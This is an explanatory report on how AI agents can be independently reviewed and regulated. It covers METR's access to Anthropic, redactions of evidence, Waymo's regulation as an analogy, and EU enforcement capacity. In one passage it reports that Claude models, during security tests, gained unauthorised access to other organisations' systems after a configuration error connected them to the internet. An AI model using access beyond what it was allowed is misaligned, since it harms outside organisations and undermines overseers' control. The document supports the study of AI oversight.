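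Five days before the October review appeared, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. METR published two reports in November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers move faster.

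With more access, METR could check more of Anthropic's claims, but its own findings became harder for readers to check. Readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself said had several plausible interpretations. METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they mattered to its conclusions.

Preparing for a review can expose problems before the review begins. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking security tests and had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while gathering transcripts for METR, staff found a set that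 the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

### How regulators supervise Waymo's cars

Waymo's driverless taxis show how institutions can oversee a system without anyone approving each action. A car can request advice from Waymo's staff in a confusing situation, but it does the driving itself. Public authorities decide where the cars may operate, collect data on crashes, and can restrict or stop the service, but they don't review individual turns.

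In California, Waymo needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles to run its driverless cars and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The federal road safety agency requires Waymo to report crashes, and can investigate defects and order recalls. A recall is often a software update, which can correct the same fault in every car.

Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. Waymo did the analysis itself, but others can test the result because police and insurers also record crashes. The distance is too short for a reliable comparison of deaths. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate one would expect only about three over the whole distance.

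Waymo's good average didn't prevent a specific failure. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from freeways after several of its cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo then paused freeway rides nationwide but kept its cars running on city streets. Later that month, the car news site Carscoops reported that Waymo had issued two safety recalls, one for a fault it couldn't yet fix.

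A firm can restrict an agent in the same way. If an agent handles refunds well but makes mistakes in the live database, the firm can withdraw its database access and let it continue with refunds. This works only if the firm has given the agent separate permissions for each kind of work.

The method depends on honest data. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information. The method would also be harder to apply to office agents. A crash usually leaves a damaged car and often a witness, while a wrong figure in a spreadsheet may go unnoticed. There is also no obvious equivalent of a mile, since one agent task may be correcting a spelling mistake and the next moving a company's payroll.

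### What reviewing institutions often lack

An institution that reviews agents needs access to the evidence, people who understand it, and independence from the company. It also needs to act quickly and be able to stop the system. METR has expertise and, since October, unusual access at Anthropic, but it can only publish its findings. European regulators will have far more power. Gardhouse and colleagues list the regulators' rights to demand documents and training data, inspect business premises without notice, see source code under certain conditions, and order a company to withdraw a system from the market.

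Regulators may not have enough people to use their powers well. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy analysts as well as technical specialists. Gardhouse and colleagues blame the shortage on slow recruitment and uncompetitive pay. National authorities are trying to hire the same scarce experts, and the companies they supervise can usually pay more.

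Independence also depends partly on money. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and shouldn't depend on it financially. The committee that writes the EU's technical standards has a similar problem, because most of its members come from industry. Academics and civil society groups are allowed to take part but often lack the staff.

A regulator also has to find out that something has gone wrong. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report a serious incident once they have established a causal link to the system. With agents, the fault may lie in the model, a tool, the deployer's settings or a combination of these, and each company may hold only part of the record. So the link can be hardest to establish when several companies most need to learn about the failure. The Act gives people no right to sue for a breach, so someone harmed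 by an agent can complain to the regulator or look for a claim under another law.
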